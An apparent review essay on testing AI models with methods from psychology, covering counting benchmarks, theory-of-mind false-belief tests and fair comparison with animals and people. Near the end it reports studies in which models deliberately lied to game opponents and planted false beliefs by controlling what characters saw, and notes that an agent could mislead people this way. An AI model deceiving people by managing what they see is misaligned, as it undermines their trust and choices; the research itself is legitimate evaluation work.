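All these networks were small, and their builders trained either the network itself or an added layer for the task. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi tested general-purpose models in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (2025). They showed seven vision-language models simple pictures of up to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects and asked how many items each picture contained. They also asked five image generators to draw a given number of items.

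Testolin and colleagues scored the models with a standard from child development. A child is a "three-knower", for example, if she answers "three" at least 67% of the time when there are three items and less than 50% of the time when there are not. Two older models were one-knowers, like many children under three. GPT-4V, Gemini Pro and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL reached the four-knower level, and none exceeded it. Since people can recognise four items without counting, the researchers suggest that the models could not count at all.

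That seems too strong for the larger Qwen model, which was right on 89% of the pictures. Even if it made no mistakes up to four, it must have been right about 82% of the time from five to ten. Someone who estimated with w = 0.15 would get only about 36% of those exactly right.

The researchers also compared each model's answers with those of a simulated person who subitizes up to four and estimates beyond that with w = 0.15. Gemini Pro had the highest correlation, 0.93, partly because its accuracy of 60% was close to the simulated person's expected accuracy of about 62%. A model that counted perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.8, lower than that of LLaVA, which got 37% of the pictures right. A high correlation therefore means that a model makes mistakes like an estimator's, not that it counts accurately.

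The image generators did worse, and the best one drew the right number 44% of the time. In a few cases, they arranged the wrong number of dots in the shape of the requested digit. Training data may be part of the problem. In two large collections of captioned images, large numbers were much rarer than small ones, and the number in some captions did not match the picture.

### NumerosityVLM

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the classic controls to newer models. Their benchmark has 10,800 images, 50 for each combination of six conditions, three types of object and 12 numbers from 1 to 100. They tested seven open models, of which four formed a stronger group and three a weaker one.

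| Condition | What the pictures contain | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Objects of constant size, so total area grows with number | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Size control | Constant total area, so objects shrink as number rises | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Spacing control | Constant spread, so crowding grows with number | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| No texture | Plain coloured silhouettes | 72.1% | 18.2% |
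| No shape | Coloured dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| No colour | Grey dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

The size control significantly raised accuracy in both groups, whereas it should have lowered accuracy if the models had been judging total area. The spacing control made no significant difference. These results are evidence against the simplest shortcuts. However, the size control also made objects easier to see. A single object measured about 50 by 50 pixels in the baseline and 500 by 500 in the size control, and objects shrank to the baseline size only when there were 100 of them. This could explain much of the weaker models' improvement.

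The scores also do not measure exact counting, because the models chose from 12 widely spaced options. A model that saw 46 objects only had to distinguish 46 from the nearest other options, 29 and 74. With 20 to 100 objects, the stronger models averaged 52%, while an unbiased estimator with w = 0.15 that picked the nearest option would score about 83%.

Fu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the number from each layer of a model. The probes succeeded from early in the visual part, even in models whose answers were usually wrong. The stronger and weaker models differed mainly in the later, language-producing layers, which suggests that the weaker ones lose the information while producing an answer. Fu and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational. A probe could also have succeeded by reading total area, because the pictures used for the probes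 showed coloured dots of constant size, so total area grew in step with number.

### Numbers a model can compare but not name

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap with pictures of Go boards. They trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. The model was always right up to 49 stones and always wrong from 50 on, even though it had learned the number words. Its wrong answers were often 49, 5 or 6.

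A probe trained on boards with up to 49 stones could still detect every black stone on boards with up to 120. Pang and colleagues added up these detections and treated the total as a number represented inside the model. Because the researchers did the adding, the result shows that the model represents each stone, but not that it represents the total.

Their comparison task is better evidence. They asked the model whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, it was right over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it could often match quantities it could not name. Since all the stones were the same size, it may have been matching the amount of black rather than the number of stones.

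A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, also did far better with text than with pictures. When it counted characters, its wrong answers were close to the correct count, often off by one, but its wrong answers for stones were widely scattered. The model seems to use different procedures for the two tasks.

### Giving the model a finger

Young children often touch each object as they count, which helps them keep track. In *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026), Jia, Geng and colleagues gave nine vision-language models a way to do the same.

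The researchers first measured each model's exact range by showing it pictures of dots and asking for a direct answer. They smoothed the results so that accuracy never rose with the number of dots, then took the largest number at which accuracy was at least 80%. This measure, R80, ranged from 3 dots for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. R80 is sensitive to mistakes on small numbers of dots. Grok 4.20 had the shortest range but got more dot pictures right than five of the other models, and its range could plausibly be as high as 20.

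A model with a range of 150 is not necessarily subitizing 150 dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash may well have been counting, since it typically produced 480 tokens of hidden reasoning before it answered, and over 3,000 when there were 150 dots.

To find out how counts go wrong, Jia and colleagues used five principles that the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out in 1978:

- One-to-one: each item gets exactly one number word.
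- Stable order: the number words always come in the same order.
- Cardinality: the last word gives the size of the set.
- Abstraction: any kind of thing can be counted.
- Order irrelevance: the count is the same wherever it starts.

In the marking condition, a model gave coordinates, and a program drew numbered tags at those points. The model then saw the tagged picture and could add more tags or answer. The program could not recognise objects, so the model had to find them itself. But because the program numbered the tags, the experiment could not test stable order.

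The researchers knew where every object was, so they could classify each tag. A tag was *on target* if they could match it to an object, a *duplicate* if the object nearby already had a tag, and a *phantom* if there was no object nearby. An object without a tag was *omitted*. "Nearby" usually meant within half the typical distance between neighbouring objects. In one picture of 25 apples, a model placed 24 tags, all on target, and answered 24. It respected cardinality but omitted one apple.

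In the table, pointing error is the typical distance between an on-target tag and its object, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side. The last three columns show counts per 100 objects, with dot pictures and crowded photographs combined.

| Model | R80 | Dot pictures correct, direct answer | Dot pictures correct, with tags | Pointing error | Omitted | Duplicate | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
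| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66% | 50% | 34.1 | 69.1 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 38% | 11.9 | 46.6 | 10.6 | 45.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 28% | 29.4 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 36% | 8.7 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36% | 50% | 5.1 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 18% | 40.4 | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 62% | 33.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 |
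| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 96% | 10.7 | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 94% | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

Each model did the task on dots, crowded photographs and photographs with up to ten objects. Tags reliably improved accuracy in only two of these 27 comparisons, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on dots and Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs with up to ten objects, and reliably reduced it in four, all on dots.

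The main reason is poor aim. In a picture 768 pixels wide, GPT-5 mini's tags that counted as on target were typically 31 pixels from the centre of a dot with a radius of 14 pixels, so they usually landed outside the dot. Models with better aim mostly failed by skipping objects in crowded scenes, and rarely tagged anything twice. Children make a similar pattern of mistakes.

Models also seldom checked their work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed a second round of tags in only 17% of its attempts. The instruction to look for missed objects tended to make it guess a higher number instead of looking again, so its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 45.5% when the researchers removed that instruction. Some models made little use of their tags. Grok 4.5's answer matched the number of tags in only 37% of cases.

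A model could also decide on a number first and then place that many tags. To test this, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag before returning the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it 84% of the time, and its final answer usually matched the number of tags it could see. GPT-5 mini replaced it only 33% of the time. So when models that point accurately have tags, the tags are part of how they reach the answer. On crowded photographs, however, the number of tags often differed from the same model's direct answer, so the tags may be weak evidence of how it counts without them.

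### What an error curve can show

The methods borrowed from psychology have probably worked best for studying number. Each question has an undisputed right answer, and that answer can be any size, so researchers can study how errors grow with the number as well as how often they occur. Psychologists have long disputed whether subjects respond to number or to area, which gave researchers specific alternatives to test, and those tests changed the conclusions about several networks. Using dots also avoids written digits, which models split into tokens in ways that can affect arithmetic.

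A human-like error curve is weak evidence of a human-like mechanism. If a model counts items one at a time and has a 10% chance of missing each, the standard deviation of its answers is √(n × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.95 for 10 items and 1.9 for 40. The spread doubles, whereas under Weber's law it would quadruple, so a careful experiment could distinguish this model from an estimator.

But suppose the model misses 5% of items in half the pictures and 25% in the others, perhaps because some are more crowded. The spread then rises from about 1.5 to 4.5, much closer to Weber's law, and the model underestimates large sets as people do, even though it is still counting.

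Very different kinds of training can also produce similar curves. Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, trained a network on scenes of at most three objects to tell whether someone had added an object, removed one or shaken the scene. Its internal representations still put pictures of up to 30 objects in nearly the right order by number, formed separate groups for the first few numbers, and slightly underestimated larger ones. Unlike the network that Nasr and colleagues used, it had not been trained on photographs, and it had not been trained to reconstruct images either.

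Near-perfect accuracy up to four does not prove subitizing either. The small Go model was perfect up to 49 because its training pictures went no higher. A commercial model that starts making errors above four or five may have seen mostly small numbers in captions.

Changing how a model does the task is more informative. Children count neat rows more accurately than scattered objects. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered directly, it was right on 51% of regular arrangements, 58% of random ones and 67% of clustered ones. With tags, the order reversed, and it got 90%, 79% and 71% right. The model could have been multiplying rows by columns, so Jia and colleagues also tried hexagonal grids and grids with gaps, where that would not work. With tags, it still got 85% and 90% of those right, compared with 55% of random arrangements with the same numbers of dots. Its accuracy fell to 30% when a square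 grid was tilted by 20 to 40 degrees, presumably because it could no longer work along the rows.

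## Can language models work out what others believe?

In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. They studied how well chimpanzees could predict what their keepers would do. But a chimpanzee can often predict behaviour in such tests without considering anyone's beliefs. If it and its keeper both know where the food is, it can predict where the keeper will go from the food's location alone.

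Child psychologists removed this shortcut with the false-belief task, which asks what someone will do when their belief differs from the facts. Researchers at first agreed that children pass from about the age of four, as van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues recount in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023). Sceptics objected that the task also requires language and self-control, so others developed simpler versions that record where a child looks. Infants of 15 months seemed to pass these, but psychologists still dispute whether the infants were attributing beliefs. Language models can read, so researchers have mostly given them the written versions for older children.

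### Two stories and their controls

In the *unexpected transfer* task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. He should look for it in the basket, because he doesn't know that Mark moved it. Psychologists also call this the Sally–Anne test, after the characters in a well-known version.

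In the *unexpected contents* task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and does not look inside, so she should think it contains chocolate.

A subject could get both stories right by assuming the character is always wrong. Researchers therefore add true-belief controls, in which a small change to the story gives the character no reason to be mistaken. The table shows how three simple rules would do on the popcorn story and its controls.

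| Version of the story | Correct answer | Rule: name what is inside | Rule: name what is not inside | Rule: name what the label says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam only reads the label | Chocolate | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Sam looks inside first | Popcorn | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Sam's cousin tells her what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

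In the controls for the other story, either John sees Mark move the cat, Mark tells John about the move, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket. Researchers can also reverse each version, for example by putting chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn", to check whether a model is just more likely to produce one of the words.

No rule in the table passes all four versions, but a slightly longer one would. That rule is to name what the label says unless the story mentions that Sam looked inside or heard from someone. A person knows many other ways Sam could find out, such as smelling the popcorn, but the controls cannot show whether a model knows them too.

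### Early successes

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 models on 40 new tasks, 20 of each type. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and the reversed versions of all four. For each of these eight stories, a model had to say what was true and what the character believed, and it solved the task only if all 16 answers were right.

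GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Kosinski compares this to the performance of the average six-year-old, as reported in a review of 178 studies. The comparison is rough, because those studies usually scored children less strictly. A model that answered each question correctly 98% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of each other, would solve only 72% of his tasks.

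An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% after he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%.

He also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first it predicted that Sam would say she had found popcorn. Its prediction shifted towards chocolate after the sentence about the label, and it predicted chocolate with certainty after the sentence about her not looking inside. In the control where she looked inside, it still answered "chocolate" 11.5% of the time.

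Other studies extended the test to beliefs about beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than children aged seven and eight on stories about what one character thinks another believes. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six nested mental states, which are longer versions of "I think that you believe that she knows".

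### Passing and failing for the wrong reason

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, with 15 separate sessions per model and test. About 50 people took each test. The models and the people all scored near the maximum on the false-belief test. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters say things they do not literally mean.

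The fifth test was about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will replace them. The critical question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 scored below people, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored above them, with a perfect score in all but one session.

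GPT-4 usually failed by replying that the story did not say whether Lisa knew. The researchers therefore asked whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, and GPT-4 was right every time. It could draw the inference but had not committed to it in its earlier answers.

A model that always assumes ignorance would also pass both versions of the question. To test for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction. LLaMA2-70B did not reliably distinguish the stories that suggested knowledge from the neutral ones. It had done well on the original test because the correct answer was always the same.

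Models did much worse on a set of stories with proper controls. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on 22 faux pas stories and 22 similar stories without a faux pas. The best model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer was no longer right. He tested the GPT-3.5 model that had done best in the first version of Kosinski's study, which did not yet have true-belief controls.

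| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag of popcorn is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts tells her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
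| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The answers also depended on irrelevant details. When Ullman had the model complete a sentence about what Sam loved eating, it favoured popcorn in the version of the story with a transparent bag. When that story accidentally included an extra space, the model favoured chocolate instead.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Kosinski replies that eight stories cannot show how often a model fails, and that a model may fail on a story about a transparent bag because it does not understand transparency.

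Kosinski is right that a few chosen examples cannot show how often a model fails. Shapira and colleagues therefore wrote up to four altered versions of each of his false-belief stories, and the models did worse on those than on the originals. With Kosinski's own controls, the older model solved only a fifth of the tasks, which also supports Ullman's conclusion about that model.

### Do people and newer models pass?

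Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble people. When Strachan and colleagues gave similar stories to 757 people, the participants failed on half of the changes. The wording may be part of the reason. Ullman's story with transparent containers ends with the statement that John does not know what happened while he was away, so a reader could think the question is about what John believes before he looks around.

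Adults can disagree about even ordinary false-belief stories. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used four containers instead of two. Alice puts her violin in the blue one, and her sister moves it to the red one. Depending on the condition, only 59–71% of people's responses favoured the blue container. GPT-5 predicted 80–85%, misled by its knowledge of the literature on false-belief tasks. In about half of its reasoning, it cited studies in which 80–90% of people chose the original container, but those studies typically used two containers.

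*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tests newer models on changes like Ullman's. It uses new stories because the originals might be in the models' training data. It includes two stories for each of seven changes and scores both the answer and the reasoning. The table separates out the four stories in which the character could see the object because it was in a transparent container or on top of something.

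| Model | Average score, object in plain sight | Average score, other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 90% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

The newer models handled most of the changes that had caused GPT-3.5 to fail, especially when they reasoned before answering. In one of the stories Claude got wrong, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it. In its reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

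De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. Another possibility is that the models recognise a familiar plot and overlook the differences. Asking whether Adu can see the flower when he comes in could help to separate these explanations. A model that answers yes but still predicts that he will go to the chest understands the scene but is not using that understanding in its prediction. The stories also need testing on people, because many struggled with Ullman's versions.

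Results on an older set of stories suggest that extra reasoning can make models too ready to assume a false belief. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these scores from a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and others:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, little reasoning | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
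| o3-mini, much reasoning | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true-belief questions fell by the same 37 percentage points. It was no better at telling the two apart. A test with only false-belief questions would have made this look like a large improvement.

### The same answer by a different route

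In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), the researchers argue that much of the dispute comes from two different ideas of what it means to have a theory of mind. Suppose a person sees some actions, A, and infers the mental states behind them, M. The person's mind performs some computation, *f*, that leads from one to the other:

M = *f*(A)

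Given the same actions, a language model performs a computation *f′* and arrives at M′. There is *answer matching* if M′ is the same as M, and *computation matching* if *f′* is the same kind of computation as *f*. Studies that credit models with a theory of mind mostly test for answer matching, while critics use altered stories to argue that the computations differ. Both can be right, because different computations can produce the same answer.

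Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and, if it recognises itself, reaches for its forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this would not make the test useless for children, since there is no reason to think children follow the same rule.

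Computation matching is hard to test because psychologists disagree about what *f* is. People may have something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and work backwards from actions to beliefs and desires, much as the Bayesian model did on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. They may instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or go directly from visible cues to a judgement.

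Altered stories are also an imperfect way to compare computations. Like the altered letter-string problems, they can add an unrelated difficulty, and they may not stay new for long. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", where developers may keep updating closed models with new test items, so that the models pass them while the underlying computation stays the same. Ullman raised a similar concern in 2023 and acknowledged in a footnote that publishing his own stories probably made the problem worse.

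Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend combining several kinds of experiment, as researchers do with animals, and testing whether learned associations could explain the results.

### Fitting a formula to the choices

One way to look beyond the answers is to ask which strategy best explains a long series of choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee repeatedly decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee against a program that adapted to their choices. The researchers compared several formulas for how a player might choose, including these three:

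- The player repeats whatever has paid off, without considering the opponent.
- The player predicts the opponent from the opponent's past choices.
- The player also considers how their own choices will influence the opponent.

The third formula fitted the people's choices best. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. It also did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adapted to how sophisticated its opponents were.

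Payoffs alone would have been a misleading measure of how well the models predicted the employer's choices. Several models earned much more when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice first. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, although its predictions were wrong more often than right. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Even a formula that fits well is only the best of those the researchers tried, and an untested one might fit better.

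### When does belief tracking appear in training?

Developmental psychologists learn about an ability by finding out when it appears and what comes before it. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, did this with saved copies of language models from different points in their training. They used 192 short transfer stories and compared the probabilities that each copy gave to the object's first and last locations:

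log₂(*p*(first location) / *p*(last location))

A positive value is correct if the character missed the move, and a negative value is correct if the character saw it.

Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved on the task, and only late in their initial training. The smallest Olmo2 model did not improve despite training on a large amount of text. Pythia models of all sizes stayed at chance, probably because they had seen about a tenth as much text. Improvement seems to require both a large enough model and enough training.

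The verb in the story's last sentence strongly affected the models' answers. On false-belief stories, the two larger Olmo2 models were above chance when the character "thinks" the object is somewhere, but below chance when the character "looks for" it. "Thinks" also made them more likely to wrongly choose the old location when the character had seen the object being moved. Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these true-belief stories dropped suddenly as its accuracy on false-belief stories rose. It seems to have learned, in part, to treat "thinks" as a sign that the character is mistaken. Later training to follow instructions improved its answers to the "looks for" version.

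The models generally learned to report simple facts, such as where the object was and who had moved it, before they could do the false-belief task, as one would expect if belief tracking builds on understanding the scene. But their understanding was incomplete. When Rivière and colleagues asked about the character who had moved the object, the 13-billion-parameter model's answer still depended on whether the other character had seen the move. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat.

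Psychologists can also use language models to study where people's ability to work out what others believe comes from. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the reasoning. If a language model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough to learn the task. If the character's knowledge still affected people's answers after researchers controlled for those probabilities, people would probably be using something else as well.

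### Acting on someone else's belief

A model can describe a person's belief correctly without using it to predict what that person will do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which Mary picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps. Models correctly identify that she does not know about the mould, but often predict that she will report it instead of paying.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, drew on experiments with infants and apes to design a game in which models have to act on beliefs. The player has a teammate and two opponents, and reads about people entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers. One character then has to name what is in a certain container, and a correct answer earns a point for that character's team. Before the character answers, the player can either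 pass or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask someone a question.

Suppose the teammate leaves after seeing a ball go into a box, and someone then replaces the ball with a banana. If the teammate has to answer, the player should spend half a point to tell them about the banana. If the teammate saw the swap, or an opponent has to answer, the player should pass. A player who always chose the same action would be right only half the time.

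Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When the models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest ones matched people at judging what others knew, but none could reliably identify when its own information might be out of date, for example because it had left the room before everyone else. When they could reason first, the best models were nearly perfect on every part of the test.

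He also made the stories longer, either by adding events that changed nobody's beliefs or by adding changes of belief. For the models that answered without reasoning, the extra events made little difference, but the extra changes of belief lowered accuracy. This matched control is some of the better evidence that models track beliefs, because a model that was merely confused by longer stories should have done worse in both cases.

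### Coordinating without communicating

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested shared knowledge with a game for two copies of a model. Each copy has a profession, and both must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. They need to find a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out to both. In an invented example, a baker and a gardener see "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "day".

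| Who knows what | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Herbs | It suits both of them |
| Only the gardener knows the other's profession | Oven | Both know that one player is a baker |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Day | It does not depend on either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the 14 models managed only 20–30% in the second, compared with the roughly 6% expected from random choices. The player who knew both professions typically failed to account for what the other player didn't know. The third condition was hardest, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew.

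Here, models assigned only a profession often treated their private knowledge as shared. These errors are relevant to Strachan and colleagues' suggestion that false-belief tasks may be easier for a language model than for a person, because the model has no perspective of its own to set aside.

Gemini's lead is harder to interpret, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and may have found its own word associations easier to recognise. The researchers decided on the expected choices by argument, and people might not always agree with those choices. In the third condition, for instance, "day" does not obviously stand out.

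### Planting a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models had to give characters certain beliefs by moving people and objects rather than by talking. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model can bring them both there, send Liam out and then move Ava to another room. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

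GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals and was the only one of six models to do better than people, although its success varied more across settings. The comparison is loose because the 40 participants used a drag-and-drop display and had first passed two simple tasks. The researchers also turned each goal into a set of questions about a finished story. For false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it had to answer questions. If it had passed 80% of the question sets, it would have achieved about a third of the goals. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so answering questions may no longer be much easier than acting for the strongest models.

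Every model, like the people tested, created true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is weak evidence that models are reluctant to deceive. Creating a false belief is harder because it requires hiding something from the character.

### What the tests have measured

Kosinski found that models' scores on his two kinds of story correlated at 0.98, and suggested that a single ability explained both. But his models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so their scores on almost any two language tests would probably have correlated strongly. In Ackerman's game, the scores of models that answered without reasoning were correlated across most tasks, but their scores for recognising their own ignorance were unrelated to the rest. Rivière and colleagues point out that even in people, false-belief scores are only weakly related to other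 measures of social understanding. Passing one of these tests is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind in general.

Researchers have had more success measuring whether a model can track who has seen or heard what in a short written scene. The best models of 2025 and 2026 can do this about as well as people when they reason before answering, and can use that information to choose an action. They are less reliable when the scene resembles a familiar plot whose usual answer is wrong here, and nobody has shown that they use the same computation as people.

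Matching answers may be enough to concern evaluators of persuasion and deception. An AI agent that can predict what someone will believe could mislead them just by controlling what they see. In Ackerman's game, models that reasoned first often gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who had a true belief, and kept quiet when the belief was already false. The rules allowed lying, so this shows skill at deception but not a tendency to deceive users. How the models produce their answers matters when evaluators want to know whether that skill would carry over to untested situations.

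## How can machines be compared fairly with animals and people?

Several of the comparisons so far have been uneven. People solved the ConceptARC puzzles from coloured pictures, while o3 got its best score from grids of numbers. The networks on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark were trained on 28,000 episodes that the infants never saw. Comparative psychologists face this problem whenever they give two species the same task, because a dog and a parrot differ in what they notice, how they can respond and what they will work for.

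A fair comparison gives each subject access to the information the task depends on, a response it can make, and comparable instruction and practice. The procedures don't have to be identical. A pigeon can peck at the right answer and a monkey can touch it, as long as the researcher checks that this difference did not produce the result.

### When the test hides the ability

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, warn against overattribution (crediting a subject with an ability it lacks) and underattribution (missing an ability it has). Their example of underattribution is the domestic dog, which for a time seemed to lack object permanence.

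Studies using tasks other than invisible displacement now suggest that dogs have object permanence. In the invisible displacement task, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a place the dog cannot see, leaves the reward there, and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did not reliably find the reward, apparently because they could not work out where it had gone. Later research showed that they were following the container instead of the reward. In a 2014 experiment, moving the reward in a container lowered dogs' scores even when they could see where it went.

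Language models can face a similar obstacle in arithmetic. They receive text as tokens, and a long number may be split into several tokens of a few digits each. Suppose a model has to add 1234567 and 654321, and its software splits numbers into groups of up to three digits.

| Where the grouping starts | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 654 · 321 |
| From the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 654 · 321 |

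When digits are grouped from the left, the last group is 7 in one number and 321 in the other, so the model cannot simply add matching groups. Grouping from the right lines up the units, as people do on paper. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz report that this change can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. The original failure still matters to anyone who needs a correct sum, but it is poor evidence that the model cannot add.

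A researcher could explain away any failure this way, so the explanation needs its own test. The 2014 dog experiment provided one by keeping the container but letting the dogs see the reward move. If the container still causes trouble when the dogs have nothing to infer, it probably contributes to their failures in the original task too.

Extra demands can also distort comparisons between models. Hu and Frank found that the demands that hid small models' knowledge of grammar lowered performance most in models with fewer parameters or less training data. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much more a larger model has learned than a smaller one, just as complicated instructions can exaggerate the difference between a three-year-old and a five-year-old.

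The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines as well as people. They can give the machine some human limitations, give people some of the machine's, or adapt the task to each. For example, a vision network may label a meaningless pattern "armadillo", which no person would do. But the network has to choose from a fixed list of objects, whereas a person can call it just a pattern. People did better than chance when Zhou and Firestone asked them to guess which label a network had chosen for such pictures.

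Equalising the conditions will not remove every difference. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz point out that networks can match people's accuracy on ordinary photographs but fail on images with changes too small for people to notice. They consider it overattribution to credit such a network with human-like object recognition.

### Five principles from animal research

*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) draws on animal research to propose five principles for testing language models. Most overlap with Mitchell's six, but the animal studies behind them show the purpose of each principle.

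1. Look for other explanations and design controls against them. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right over 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, not a general rule of matching.
2. Vary the stimuli. Pigeons doing a similar task memorised the answers when the researchers used a small set of pictures, such as 24, but learned a general rule when the set was much larger, up to 768.
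3. Study the types of failure. A pattern of errors can show which strategy a subject used, whereas a total score usually can't.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without claiming that the adults think about what a pup knows. Rane and colleagues suggest "functional theory of mind" for a model that passes belief tests.
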